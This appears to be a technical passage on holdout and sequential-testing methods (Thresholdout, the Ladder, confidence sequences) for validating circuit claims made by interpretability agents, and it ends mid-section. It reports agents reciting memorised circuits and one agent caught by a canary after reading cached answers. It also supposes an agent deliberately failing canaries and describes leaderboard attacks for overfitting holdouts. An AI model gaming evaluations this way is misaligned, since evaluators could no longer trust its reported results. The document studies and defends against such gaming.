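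The evaluator can therefore publish everything except the random seed, the number that determines which pairs the generator produces. Once the agent has submitted its claim, the evaluator takes a seed from a source that nobody controls, such as the next draw of a public lottery. The generator then produces 1,000 pairs and, for each pair, picks the corruption and the outside heads to replace. A public source stops the evaluator from trying several seeds and keeping the result it prefers. Afterwards, anyone can check the score by entering the same seed.

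A graphics card can run a new test on GPT-2 Small in seconds, because computing recovery on 1,000 pairs takes only 3,000 runs on short sentences, or roughly 10¹³ arithmetic operations. A stored secret set avoids even that computation, but someone has to secure it, run a submission server, control access, and replace the set if it leaks. Outsiders also can't reproduce a score while the set is secret.

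A stored set makes it easier to compare claims submitted months apart, because every claim is scored on the same pairs. An evaluator who draws new tests can get much of this advantage by collecting frozen claims until a deadline and scoring them all on one draw. The evaluator can also rescore older claims on that draw, since they are already frozen.

A generator can't produce new ARC questions or go beyond the sentence templates written for it. The evaluator can sometimes wait for new data instead. In *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, Shin (2026) had an agent search for better ways to combine professional forecasts of economic growth in the euro area. The agent ran 661 experiments in three separate searches, using data up to 2016. Shin added the data for 2017 to 2025 only after the searches had ended, so the agent could not have found the holdout in its workspace. Shin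 then scored each search's final method once. For a language task, an evaluator could similarly collect text published after the agent froze its claim.

### Circuits the agent already knows

Shin warns that even when the holdout is kept out of the workspace, a language model may have read about the later years during training. Similarly, an interpretability agent that remembers a published circuit can pass a freshly drawn test without discovering anything.

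Signs that an agent is recalling a published result are easy to miss. Haklay and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 never mentioned recognising the IOI task while it analysed the circuit, although it could list the published attention heads when asked. Most of its explanations did not use the original paper's terminology, and they did not match the published roles perfectly. Claude could also guess well without remembering a result exactly. For a task in which a network tracks which object is in which box, it proposed an algorithm much like the published one without running any experiments.

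To find out whether the agent used its experiments at all, Haklay and colleagues corrupted them. They scrambled the output of each tool at random and gave the agent a mixture of real and scrambled results:

result = (1 − α) · real + α · scrambled

At α = 0 the agent saw the true results, and at α = 1 it saw only scrambled ones. The agent ran the IOI analysis three times at each of seven settings of α. Accuracy was how often another model could match the agent's description of a head to its published role. It fell substantially once α exceeded 0.7, whereas an agent that was only reciting the IOI paper should have done about as well at every setting.

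The agent therefore relied on evidence to some extent. Lower settings are harder to interpret, because accuracy barely changed even when half of each result was noise. The agent may have worked out the real pattern despite the noise or filled the gaps from memory. The test also can't show whether the agent would have reached the same explanations from the same evidence if it had never read the paper.

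An evaluator could make exact recall useless by shuffling the heads within each layer of GPT-2 Small. The network would compute the same function, but the published indices would point to the wrong heads. An agent that remembers what kinds of head to expect would still have an advantage, so the better safeguard is to test it on a network or a behaviour that nobody has published on.

That leaves the evaluator without an expert explanation to compare against, and Haklay and colleagues propose a check that doesn't need one. If two heads do the same job, swapping them should make little difference. Each head has one set of weights that determines which positions it reads from and another that determines what information it passes on. The researchers swap each set in turn between two heads, measure how much the network's next-word probabilities change on 40 prompts, and average the two changes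 to get a distance between the heads. They then compute the silhouette score, a standard clustering measure that runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when heads that the agent grouped together are closer to each other than to heads in other groups.

For IOI in GPT-2 Small, the published groups scored 0.21 and random groups averaged −0.28. The agent's groups averaged 0.03, and its best attempt reached 0.12. Across the five tasks tested, groups with higher scores tended to agree more with the published ones, except for IOI in the Pythia model, where score and agreement were almost unrelated.

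The check cannot detect memorisation. An agent that recited the published IOI groups would score 0.21, far above the agent's average from its own analysis. The check is useful because researchers can apply it to circuits that no paper has explained, where the agent has nothing to recite. It measures only how the agent groups the heads, so a holdout is still needed to test whether the circuit produces the behaviour. Haklay and colleagues describe the check as a proof of concept.

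### Other leaks

An agent that can download data may accidentally import part of the test set. Ning and colleagues let agents search for outside measurements to help predict the properties of molecules, such as how quickly the body clears a drug. Public chemistry datasets often repackage the same experiments, so a program that the agents could not edit checked each new file and rejected the whole file if it contained more than 5% of the test molecules. Three files failed, with overlaps between 64% and 89%, and using them would have produced large but meaningless gains.

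The program had access to the test molecules but not to the measurements to be predicted. A rejection still gives some information about which molecules are in the test, so an agent that could submit many small files might reconstruct the list. A circuit evaluator who screens an agent's prompts against a stored holdout would have the same problem, and could avoid it by drawing the holdout after the freeze.

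Wahi's system also includes "canary" cases, meant to catch unanticipated leaks. No honest agent could produce their stored answers, so a perfect score triggers an audit. A canary caught one agent that had read cached answers. In a circuit test where the agent predicts the effects of interventions, the evaluator could store a few false results among the real ones. An agent whose predictions matched the false results would almost certainly have read the file. The method fails if the agent recognises the canaries and gets them wrong on purpose, which Wahi acknowledges but has not observed.

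### How little a small frozen set can show

Several recent agent systems follow the sealed procedure fairly closely. Their results show why it is useful and how much it depends on the amount of test data. Ning and colleagues had agents make up to 100 attempts to improve a prediction pipeline for 22 molecular properties. The best change to the model code improved validation scores by 4.1% on average. When the researchers froze that version and scored it once on held-out molecules, the improvement was 0.3%.

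They attribute the loss mainly to picking the best of many attempts on small validation sets. That is plausible, because the validation score rose steadily as attempts accumulated while the held-out score stayed near zero. But the first version that the search kept already had a gap between the two scores, so differences between the validation and test molecules could explain some of the loss. On another benchmark, adding outside data improved validation scores by 2.2% and lowered test scores by 1.9%. They attribute this to a mismatch between the new data and the test, but the benchmark covers only four properties, so one or two could determine the average.

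The methods from Shin's three searches all beat a simple average of the forecasts on the data the agent had used, with errors 14%, 49% and 19% lower. On the later, held-out data, the first two methods' errors were 5% and 19% lower than the average's, but the third's were 9% higher. The holdout showed that the third method didn't generalize, but it gives only weak support to the other two. It contains 36 quarters, and tests of whether those two methods beat the simple average gave p-values of 0.18 and 0.13. The four quarters of 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, account for about 87% of the simple average's total squared error, so the holdout mostly measures how each method handled that year.

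Liu and colleagues held out 51 tasks, using 11 to accept or reject frozen candidates and 40 for the final evaluation. With task scores rescaled to 0–1, the half-widths are 0.41 for the 11 tasks and 0.21 for the 40. The averages of 42.0 and 44.8 cover all 51 tasks, including the 11 already used to decide which changes to keep.

Wahi's holdouts are smaller still. The largest test suite had 100 cases, with 81 for training and 19 held out. One round of optimisation raised the pass rate by 11.1 percentage points on the training cases and 10.5 points on the held-out cases, and Wahi argues that so close a match is unlikely to be a coincidence. But 10.5 points on 19 cases is only two cases. If two cases went from fail to pass and none went the other way, a round of optimisation with no real effect would do as well a quarter of the time.

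In Wahi's other suites, the holdout had only four to eight cases, so each case was worth 12 to 25 percentage points of the pass rate. The system reports the held-out pass rate after every round, but uses it only as a warning sign and never shows it to the models that write the prompts. Wahi calls a score from so few cases "a smoke alarm rather than a measurement". For suites with fewer than 20 cases, the system skips the holdout and relies on its other checks.

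## Reusable holdouts: Thresholdout and the Ladder

A sealed test gives an agent no feedback while it works, so the agent can use its whole search to improve a claim that fails outside its discovery data. The evaluator could score each version of the claim on new data, but ARC questions and hand-written templates soon run out. A reusable holdout is a compromise in which the agent queries the same holdout many times, through a mechanism that limits what each answer reveals.

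The two best-known mechanisms are Thresholdout and the Ladder. Thresholdout adds noise so that no single prompt pair has much effect on the answers. The Ladder withholds most of the scores to limit how many different transcripts the agent can receive.

### Why privacy protects a holdout

Thresholdout comes from research on differential privacy, a standard for publishing facts about a dataset while protecting each person in it. A program meets the standard if it randomises its answers so that replacing one record barely changes the probability of any answer. A parameter ε limits this change so that no answer becomes more than e^ε times as likely.

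The records in a circuit holdout are prompt pairs, and replacing one of 1,000 pairs moves mean recovery by at most 0.001. Suppose the evaluator adds noise with a typical size of 0.01 from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and has exponential tails. Any reported value is then at most e^0.1, or about 1.11, times as likely with one version of the holdout as with the other. This noise is small next to the half-width of 0.043 that the evaluator has to accept anyway.

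If the answers are private, the agent would have been almost as likely to write the same claim if any one pair were replaced, so each pair tests the claim nearly as well as a new pair would. For a claim chosen after one answer with ε = 0.1, the expected holdout score is at most 1.11 times the expected population mean. In their paper on statistical validity, Dwork and colleagues proved a stronger result that limits the error with high probability, not just on average.

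The result holds however the agent works, because anything it computes from private answers is also private, provided it has no other access to the holdout. But the protection weakens with each answer. After ten answers like the one above, the ε values add up to 1 and the factor grows from 1.11 to 2.7. More careful accounting shows that the total ε grows more slowly, roughly with the square root of the number of answers. The number of noisy scores that can be safely released is still limited, so Thresholdout releases fewer of them.

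### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues introduced Thresholdout in their paper on holdout reuse. It uses the fact that an agent already has a score from its discovery data and often needs to know only whether that score is about right. The evaluator chooses a threshold T, a noise scale σ and a budget B, and then proceeds as follows:

1. Add Laplace noise of scale 2σ to the threshold.
2. For each claim, compute the mean score on the discovery data and on the holdout.
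3. Add new noise of scale 4σ to the threshold, for this comparison only.
4. If the two scores differ by no more than the noisy threshold, return the discovery score.
5. Otherwise return the holdout score with noise of scale σ, subtract one from B, and redraw the noise from step 1.
6. When B reaches zero, stop answering.

In the IOI example, take a threshold of 0.04 and ignore the noise. If a circuit scores 0.95 on discovery pairs and 0.93 on the holdout, the evaluator returns 0.95. The agent could have computed this itself, so it learns only that the two scores are close. If the holdout score is 0.88, the evaluator returns roughly 0.88 and uses one unit of budget. Without noise on the threshold, an agent could design a claim whose two scores differ by almost exactly 0.04, so that a single pair decides the answer.

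Dwork and colleagues proved that, with high probability, every answer is within a tolerance τ of the population mean as long as fewer than B claims have discovery scores that are off by more than τ/2. The number of overfitted claims therefore limits how long the holdout can be used. The total number of queries matters much less, because the required holdout size grows only with the logarithm of the number of queries.

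They tested the mechanism on 20,000 samples, each with 10,000 attributes of random noise and a randomly chosen label, so no classifier could be more than 50% accurate on new data. Half the samples formed the training set and half the holdout. A simulated analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both halves and was at least one standard error from zero in each. The analyst then combined up to 500 of them into a classifier. With an ordinary holdout, the classifier's measured accuracy averaged more than 63% on each half across 100 repetitions. About 500 attributes should pass the check by chance, and their small accidental correlations with the holdout labels are enough to produce that accuracy.

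Thresholdout, with a threshold of 0.04 and a tolerance of 0.01, prevented essentially all overfitting to the holdout. The reported accuracy could still be wrong by up to 0.04, because the mechanism returns the training score whenever it differs from the holdout score by less than 0.04. In a second experiment, 20 attributes had a weak but real connection to the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier. The best possible accuracy in that experiment was about 61%, lower than the 63% that the ordinary holdout had given for pure noise.

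The proof requires far more data than the experiment used. For 100 queries, a tolerance of 0.1, 95% confidence and a budget of 10, the theorem requires about 14 million holdout pairs. Scoring each of the 100 claims on its own new pairs would take about 41,500 pairs in total for the same tolerance. Dwork and colleagues say that the values in the proof are not meant for direct use, and they chose smaller ones for their experiments. An evaluator who also uses smaller values gets a mechanism that probably works well, but the proof no longer guarantees it.

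### The Ladder

The organiser of a machine learning competition needs an accurate score only for each team's best submission so far. Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder around this. The organiser picks a step size η, such as 0.01, and compares each submission's score with the best score already released to that team. If the new score is better by more than η, the organiser releases it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise the team sees its old best score again.

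Scores lie between 0 and 1, so a team can improve by η at most about 1/η times, which limits the number of possible transcripts. A larger η allows fewer improvements but makes the displayed score coarser. With the best choice of η, the error is at most on the order of (log k / n)^(1/3) for k submissions and n test items. This bound grows very slowly with the number of submissions, but halving it takes about eight times as many test items. For 50 submissions and 1,000 items, the full formula gives a bound above 0.3. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) uses randomness to reduce the order of the error from n^(−1/3) to n^(−0.4).

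In practice the Ladder did much better than its bound. Blum and Hardt adapted their majority-vote attack to the Ladder by combining only the random submissions that had raised the released score. On 4,000 labels, the bias was no larger than expected from the luckiest random submission. The attack fails because each new record makes the next one harder to reach by luck, so the attacker collects few submissions worth combining.

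They also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition on predicting photo quality. The Ladder's ranking of the top ten differed from Kaggle's in only a few places, and the differences were not statistically significant. This suggests that ordinary competitors would lose little under the Ladder, but it doesn't test how well the Ladder protects against overfitting, because the competition had shown little of it.

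For these experiments, Blum and Hardt used a version that sets its own step size by requiring each submission to beat the previous best by one standard error of the difference between them. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (Zheng, 2015) shows how to exploit this rule. The attacker submits a list of labels that is half ones and half zeros, then swaps one 1 with one 0 in each new submission. The difference between two nearly identical lists has a tiny standard error, so a swap that corrects two labels counts as an improvement, and the attacker can raise the score two labels at a time. An interpretability agent that changes one head at a time would also need only a very small improvement to pass, so a fixed step is safer for circuits.

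### One bit per query

Bertran and colleagues simplified the Ladder further for research agents. Their version never returns a score during the search, only whether the new model beat the best so far. For circuits, it works like this:

```
fix a query budget T and an improvement budget K
best = none
improvements = 0

repeat up to T times:
    receive a circuit claim
    score = mean recovery on the holdout
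    if best is none or score > best:
        best = score
        keep this claim
        improvements = improvements + 1
        answer "improved"
    else:
        answer "not improved"
    if improvements = K:
        stop
```

The first claim always counts as an improvement, because there is nothing to compare it with. By the time of the j-th improvement, the transcript is determined by where the other j − 1 improvements fell among the remaining T − 1 queries. The number of possible transcripts is therefore at most

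N_j = C(T − 1, j − 1),

the number of ways to choose j − 1 positions out of T − 1. Bertran and colleagues divide the allowed error probability δ equally among the K possible improvements and apply Hoeffding's inequality to every claim the agent could have reached. The half-width at the j-th improvement is

ε_j = √( ln(2·N_j·K/δ) / (2n) )

With probability at least 1 − δ, the intervals for all the improvements are correct at once. If two intervals don't overlap, the agent has made real progress between those two points. The evaluator must fix T and K before the first query, because choosing them afterwards to suit the transcript would invalidate the count.

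Agents seem to need little feedback. Bertran and colleagues ran their agents on eight machine learning tasks, three times per task with numerical scores and three times with one-bit (yes or no) answers. On all eight tasks, the one-bit agents did as well as the others or slightly better on holdout data that neither group could query. The researchers suggest that the agents were mostly choosing between strategies different enough for a yes or no answer to show which worked better.

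With 50 queries and at most seven improvements, the half-widths on the five classification tasks ranged from 0.62 to 2.50 percentage points. The widest was for CIFAR-10, which had only 5,000 validation images. These intervals use an inequality that is tighter than Hoeffding's because it accounts for individual results varying less when their average is near 0 or 1. On CIFAR-10, where the final accuracy was about 94%, this inequality reduced the half-width from 4.70 to 2.50 points.

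With the same budgets and 1,000 IOI pairs, Hoeffding's inequality gives a half-width of 0.053 at the first improvement, compared with 0.024 for 5,000 pairs, and 0.105 at the seventh, compared with 0.047. At the seventh improvement, even a measured recovery of 1 would not establish a population mean of 0.90. The tighter inequality also applies to recovery, because scores between 0 and 1 vary most, for a given mean, when each is either 0 or 1. Under that inequality, a measured recovery of 0.95 at the seventh improvement gives an interval from about 0.891 to 0.983, and a score of 0.957 is enough to support the 0.90 threshold. The five IOI circuits that Asiaee measured had recoveries between 0.959 and 0.972, so they would all qualify.

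### Choosing the budgets

The table gives Hoeffding half-widths at 95% confidence for the last improvement allowed. Rows without a limit assume that the agent gets an answer to every query, however often it improves.

| Queries | Improvements allowed | 200 pairs | 1,000 pairs | 5,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 0.158 | 0.070 | 0.032 |
| 50 | 3 | 0.172 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 50 | 7 | 0.235 | 0.105 | 0.047 |
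| 50 | No limit | 0.307 | 0.137 | 0.061 |
| 500 | 7 | 0.301 | 0.135 | 0.060 |
| 500 | No limit | 0.935 | 0.418 | 0.187 |

Extra queries widen the interval only modestly when few improvements are allowed. With a limit of seven improvements, going from 50 queries to 500 widens the interval from 0.105 to 0.135 on 1,000 pairs. Removing that limit has little effect over 50 queries, but makes the interval nearly useless over 500.

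An agent can also use up its budget of improvements without making progress. If it submits 50 unrelated, equally good circuits, chance alone will produce about 4.5 improvements on average. Small edits use up the budget faster. In the earlier circuit-tidying example, about half the changes helped by luck, so under the one-bit Ladder the agent would reach its seventh improvement after about 13 queries, having gained only about 0.003. It would not pass, and it would have wasted its budget.

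Requiring each claim to beat the best so far by at least 0.01 would prevent this waste. A chance effect from one head almost never reaches 0.01 on 1,000 pairs in that example, so the evaluator would keep answering "not improved". The bound still holds because each answer is still a single bit. But the agent couldn't use the holdout to confirm a real improvement smaller than 0.01, and would have to use discovery data instead.

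A small holdout limits every version of the mechanism. Li and Subramani tested their circuits on 200 examples, and at that size even 20 queries with three improvements give a half-width of 0.158. If the holdout consists of new pairs from five withheld IOI templates, the Ladder protects only claims about those five templates. For claims about IOI templates in general, the holdout has a sample size of five, however many pairs it contains, and that is too few for any useful query budget.

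### What the answers mean for a circuit claim

For Thresholdout, the discovery score is the mean recovery of the claimed heads on the agent's own prompt pairs, and it has to be a reasonable guess at the holdout score. If the holdout uses different templates or corrupts prompts with a third name, the two scores may differ for reasons unrelated to overfitting, and every query could use up a unit of budget. Dwork and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds however the guess is produced. The agent could therefore submit its own guess at how the circuit will do under the new conditions, and would lose budget only when the guess was badly wrong. In a one-sided version, it would lose budget only when the guess was too high.

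To use the Ladder, the evaluator has to decide what makes one circuit better than another. Recovery alone is a poor criterion, because an agent can usually raise it by adding heads until the circuit includes most of the network. The evaluator could fix the number of heads, or subtract a small penalty for each one. With a penalty of 0.002 per head, for example, a new head has to raise mean recovery by more than 0.002 to count as an improvement. The penalty depends only on the claim, so it reveals nothing about the holdout.

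Both guarantees apply to averages of per-pair scores. An evaluator who sums the logit differences across pairs before dividing, to reduce the effect of pairs with small denominators, would need a different bound.

A list of the pairs on which its circuit failed would probably help an agent most. If most failures involved two similar names, for instance, the agent could look for a head that handles them. But such a list breaks both guarantees. A report marking each of 1,000 pairs as a pass or a failure has 2^1,000 possible values, so the half-width for the next claim is already 0.59. Naming just one failed pair after each query is not much safer, since the half-width is about 0.41 over 50 queries.

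Adding noise doesn't solve the problem either. Whether a pair appears in the list depends almost entirely on whether it is in the holdout, and differential privacy rules out revealing even a few bits about a single record. A little noise can hide one pair's contribution to an average over 1,000 pairs, but enough noise to hide a pair's presence in a list of failures would make the list useless.

The agent can get unlimited failure reports on discovery data. If its circuit does well there but the Ladder keeps returning "not improved", the evaluator can retire a random part of the holdout and give it to the agent to study in detail. The retired pairs then become discovery data, so the evaluator must score later claims, and the current best, only on the remaining pairs. The guarantee from counting possible transcripts still holds for those pairs, but the intervals are wider because there are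 fewer of them. With 500 of the 1,000 pairs left, the half-width at the seventh improvement is 0.149 instead of 0.105.

### Splitting the holdout instead

The simplest alternative is to divide the holdout into parts and use each part once. Every score then comes from data that did not influence the claim. The data required grows in proportion to the number of queries, whereas mechanisms that add noise need data that grows with the square root of that number. According to *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* (2026), the best known method needs on the order of √k/α² samples, ignoring logarithms, to answer k adaptive queries with error α. Nobody has shown whether about √k/α + 1/α² would be enough.

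Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, combined the best available proofs and found that the slower rate of growth from adding noise made it better than splitting the data only when both the dataset and the number of rounds were large. *A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees* (2019) used a new proof to greatly reduce the required dataset size. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) made the choice of method depend on the number of rounds, meaning the length of the longest chain of queries in which each depends on earlier answers. With few rounds, splitting the data or using Thresholdout can give lower error than general-purpose noise.

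The guarantees are weak partly because of the proofs. Rogers and colleagues attacked two mechanisms on datasets of 5,000 samples. For the mechanism that added Gaussian noise to every answer, the error they could cause was within a factor of 2.5 of the proven limit, so that limit is fairly tight. For Thresholdout, the gap between the error and the limit was large and grew with the number of queries. Either Thresholdout is much safer than anyone has proved, or the researchers did not find the best attack.

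Their own method, Guess and Check, takes advantage of such gaps. It divides the data into a part for making guesses and a holdout for checking them:

1. Any method, including Thresholdout, uses the first part to guess a score and the half-width of its interval.
2. The evaluator computes the score on the holdout, with an interval that allows for all the transcripts possible so far.
3. If the guessed interval contains the whole holdout interval, the evaluator releases the guess unchanged.
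4. If not, the evaluator releases a rounded holdout score, and the holdout intervals for later queries become wider.

A good guesser rarely fails the check, so the transcript stays easy to describe and the intervals stay narrow. In simulations, the method beat splitting once there were about 2,000 samples, and it answered roughly 100 times as many queries as the best proven bounds for Gaussian noise allowed. In one run with 30,000 samples, only four of 40,000 guesses failed. The evaluator doesn't have to set a budget in advance, but the intervals widen as queries accumulate. In the simplest version of the holdout, with 1,000 holdout pairs and no failures, the half-width grows from 0.048 for the first query to 0.083 for the hundredth.

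The simulated queries followed a fixed procedure, though they included deliberate attempts to overfit. Nobody appears to have tested Guess and Check with an interpretability agent, whose guesses may fail more often.

For a small circuit holdout, the choice depends mainly on what the evaluator needs to know during the search. The table compares four options for 50 queries, using Hoeffding's inequality throughout.

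| Option | What the agent learns | Half-width |
|---|---|---|
| Split 1,000 pairs into 50 parts of 20 | A score for every claim | 0.44 for each claim |
| One-bit Ladder on 1,000 pairs, seven improvements | Whether each claim improved | 0.105 at the seventh improvement |
| Unlimited feedback on 500 pairs, 500 sealed | Anything about the first 500 | 0.061 for the final claim only |
| 1,000 new pairs for every query (50,000 in all) | A score for every claim | 0.062 for each claim |

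If a generator can supply new pairs, there is little reason to use anything but the last option. If it can't, the Ladder is far better than splitting the holdout 50 ways. But sealing half the pairs is better for an evaluator who needs only one reliable score at the end. The Ladder is useful when intermediate answers also have to be reliable, for example because other researchers will build on each improved circuit as it appears.

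### Several agents and one holdout

A query budget protects the holdout only if the evaluator counts every query. Zheng showed that when one competitor has M accounts, the Ladder's error bound grows to the order of (M log k / n)^(1/3). A competitor who opens a new account for every submission gets at least as much information as from an ordinary leaderboard.

An organisation can create the same problem by accident when it runs several agents in parallel. Suppose ten agents each get their own one-bit Ladder on the same 1,000 pairs, with 50 queries and seven improvements. If the agents never exchange information, the half-width at the seventh improvement grows only from 0.105 to 0.110. If they read each other's answers, it grows to about 0.29, because each agent's claims can depend on all ten transcripts. Information can also pass between agents indirectly, through a shared notebook or a supervisor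 that passes on promising ideas, and that would be enough to create this dependence.

The evaluator can let the agents cooperate by giving them one Ladder with a shared running best and a shared budget. If the agents share 500 queries and seven improvements, the half-width is 0.135. Because they compete for those improvements, they should test each claim thoroughly on discovery data before submitting it.

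A ranking of the agents would undo this protection even if it showed no scores. Zheng describes an attacker who changes one label at a time and submits from two accounts in turn. When a change helps, one account moves ahead of the other, so the attacker learns the right label and eventually reaches a perfect score. A dashboard that ranks circuits by exact holdout recovery would let two agents compare small edits in the same way. The evaluator should therefore show circuits as tied unless their scores differ by more than the Ladder's step.

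## Sequential tests and error budgets

An evaluator with a prompt generator can test every claim on new pairs, so the agent can't use earlier answers to fit the next test. A false claim can still pass if the evaluator keeps drawing pairs until the score looks good, or if the agent submits so many claims that one passes by luck.

### Stopping when the score looks good

Suppose an evaluator draws 1,000 prompt pairs in batches of 100 and, after each batch, computes an ordinary 95% confidence interval from all the pairs so far. Each interval has a 5% chance of missing the circuit's population mean, but the chance that at least one of the ten misses is about 19%. An evaluator who stops at the first favourable interval therefore has more chances to report one that misses, even without meaning to. With no limit on the number of batches, an interval will eventually miss the mean.

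A confidence sequence avoids this problem. It is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, and with at least 95% probability all of them contain the population mean. The evaluator can therefore check the results after every pair and stop for any reason.

Asiaee builds a simple version from Hoeffding's inequality by dividing the 5% error probability among all possible sample sizes. The n-th interval gets a share of 6/(π²n²), and the shares add up to 1. The half-width after n pairs is

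b_n = √( ln(2/δ_n) / (2n) ), where δ_n = 0.05 × 6/(π²n²)

After 1,000 pairs, this half-width is 0.095, more than twice the 0.043 for a sample size fixed in advance. An evaluator who needs to check the results only ten times can give each check a tenth of the error probability, which reduces the half-width to 0.055.

### Evidence as winnings from a bet

Statisticians can often get much narrower intervals by treating a test as a betting game. Suppose the evaluator wants to rule out the null hypothesis that a circuit's mean recovery is 0.90 or less. An imaginary bettor starts with a capital of 1 and bets against the null. Before each new pair, the bettor chooses a stake λ between 0 and ½, using only the earlier scores. The pair's score then multiplies the capital by

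1 + λ × (score − 0.90)

If the null hypothesis is true, no betting strategy makes a profit on average. The capital is therefore an e-value, a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 under the null. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical methods, also explains e-values as winnings in a game that is fair when the null is true.

If the null is true, the probability that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, by Ville's inequality. The evaluator can therefore reject the null as soon as the capital reaches 20 and keep the error rate at or below 5%. According to *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026), this holds however often a researcher examines the results.

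Suppose every pair has a recovery of 0.97 and the bettor always stakes ½. Each pair multiplies the capital by 1.035, so it reaches about 2 after 20 pairs, 5.6 after 50 and just over 20 after 88. A single pair with a recovery of 0 would multiply it by 0.55, cancelling the gains from about 17 good pairs.

The evaluator can turn this test into a confidence sequence by imagining a separate bettor for each possible value of the mean, who bets that the true mean is something else. The interval contains the values whose bettors have not yet reached 20. If scores vary little from pair to pair, the bettors against wrong values reach 20 sooner, so the interval shrinks faster. Intervals based on Hoeffding's inequality don't shrink faster when scores vary less.

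### Certifying the IOI circuits

Asiaee's method, Certified Interventional Fidelity, applies confidence sequences to circuit tests. The evaluator first states the distribution of prompts and interventions over which the score is averaged, then draws tests one at a time and updates the confidence interval after each. If the interval's lower end reaches 0.90, the evaluator certifies the circuit and stops. If the test budget runs out first, the verdict is "not certified", which may mean only that the sample was too small.

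Asiaee applied it to the five IOI circuits mentioned earlier, using up to 2,000 samples and 95% confidence for each circuit separately.

| Circuit | Samples to certify 0.90, betting | Samples to certify 0.90, Hoeffding | Samples to certify 0.95, betting | Estimated recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 heads | 102 | 1,875 | 357 | 0.972 |
| 11 heads | 104 | 1,954 | 369 | 0.971 |
| 9 heads | 104 | 1,973 | 413 | 0.970 |
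| 7 heads | 118 | over 2,000 | 1,545 | 0.959 |
| 3 heads | 110 | over 2,000 | 840 | 0.964 |

The betting method needed 102 samples to certify that the 13-head circuit's recovery was above 0.90, while the Hoeffding sequence needed 1,875. Much of this 18-fold difference arises because the Hoeffding sequence needs extra samples to stay valid when the evaluator checks the result after every sample. An ordinary Hoeffding interval, with its sample size fixed in advance, would need about 356 samples to show that recovery is above 0.90 if the measured mean is 0.972. The betting method still needs fewer, and the evaluator doesn't have to guess the circuit's recovery beforehand to choose a sample size.

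Asiaee also measured how often the intervals contained the true value, using the digit classifier rather than GPT-2 Small. In the most demanding of the three protocols, the evaluator checked the interval after every ten samples and stopped as soon as it excluded a value chosen in advance. Over 500 runs at each confidence level, the betting intervals contained the true value 99.2% of the time at a nominal 99%, 96.6% at 95% and 93.0% at 90%, so coverage was above the nominal level in each case. The Hoeffding intervals contained the true value in every run of all three protocols, so they were wider than they needed to be.

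#### Aiming tests at failures

An evaluator who sees a circuit fail under one kind of intervention may want to test more of that kind. A plain average of the scores would then overrepresent that kind, so Asiaee reweights them.

Suppose the stated intervention distribution corrupts 90% of prompts with a swapped name and 10% with a third name. The circuit's mean recovery is 0.97 on the first kind and 0.60 on the second, so its population mean is 0.933. After noticing the low recovery on third names, the evaluator draws 70% of tests from the stated distribution and uses third names for the other 30%. Third names now make up 37% of the tests, and the plain average drops to 0.833.

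To correct this, the evaluator multiplies each score by the stated frequency of that kind of test divided by its actual frequency. The weight is 0.10/0.37 = 0.27 for third names and 0.90/0.63 = 1.43 for swapped names. The weighted average is 0.933 again. Because 70% of the tests come from the stated distribution, no weight can exceed 1/0.7, which keeps a few tests from dominating the estimate. The evaluator can change the aim after every test, but must choose it before seeing the next score.

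Guiding sampling toward past failures helped little in Asiaee's experiments on the digit classifier. Showing that a poor simplification agreed with the original network less than 70% of the time took a median of 88 tests with ordinary sampling and 118 with guided sampling, although guided sampling was faster in three of the five matched runs. Certifying a good simplification at 0.90 took 1,217 tests with ordinary sampling and 3,800 with guided sampling. Five runs are too few to settle the first comparison, but these results give an evaluator who wants a certificate no reason to aim at failures. The agent can look for failures on its discovery data, where it doesn't need weights.

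### A new sample for every revision

These guarantees cover one claim, fixed before its first test. The evaluator may decide when to stop and which interventions to try as the scores come in, but neither the evaluator nor the agent may rewrite the claim and score the new version on the same samples. If an agent revises its circuit after seeing 100 scores and recomputes the capital on those 100 pairs, the guarantees no longer hold, because the scores could have influenced the revision.

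Keeping the capital and continuing on new pairs doesn't help. Suppose the capital is 8 when the agent swaps a head, and the bettor then bets on the new circuit until the capital reaches 20. This is evidence that at least one of the two circuits has a mean recovery above 0.90, but it may not be the new one.

Physicists have the same problem when they search for new particles. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) points out that anytime-valid methods correct for looking repeatedly as data accumulate, but not for looking in many places.

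The evaluator can solve this by giving each revision its own new pairs, starting its capital at 1, and dividing the 5% error probability among the revisions. With 100 revisions, each gets 0.05%, so its capital must reach 2,000 instead of 20. For a good circuit, capital grows exponentially, so a target 100 times higher takes only about two and a half times as many pairs. The table shows how many pairs a circuit needs to pass at 0.90 if every pair scores exactly the circuit's mean and the bettor always stakes ½.

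| Revisions sharing the 5% | Capital needed | Mean recovery 0.97 | Mean recovery 0.95 | Mean recovery 0.92 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 88 | 122 | 302 |
| 10 | 200 | 155 | 215 | 533 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 221 | 308 | 764 |

Real scores vary, so tests usually need somewhat more pairs. About 100 pairs are enough only when a circuit scores well above the threshold and the allowed error probability isn't split among many circuits.

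If the evaluator allows up to 400 pairs per revision, 100 revisions use at most 40,000 pairs, or 120,000 runs of GPT-2 Small. The agent can study its failures on the old pairs because no later test will use them.

The evaluator doesn't need to know the number of revisions in advance. The j-th revision could get 1/(j(j+1)) of the 5%. The first would get a half, the second a sixth, and the third a twelfth. These shares never add up to more than 5%. The hundredth revision would then need about 1.6 times as many pairs as under an equal division among 100.

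The evaluator can divide the error probability in the same way when comparing several circuits that were ready before testing began. Asiaee also suggests dropping candidates once they are clearly worse than the others, and scoring two circuits on the same samples to find out which is better. In one such comparison, between two simplifications of a digit classifier, the estimated difference was 0.033. This was larger than the betting half-width of 0.016 but smaller than the Hoeffding half-width of 0.067, so only the betting interval showed a clear difference.

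### Many tests of one hypothesis

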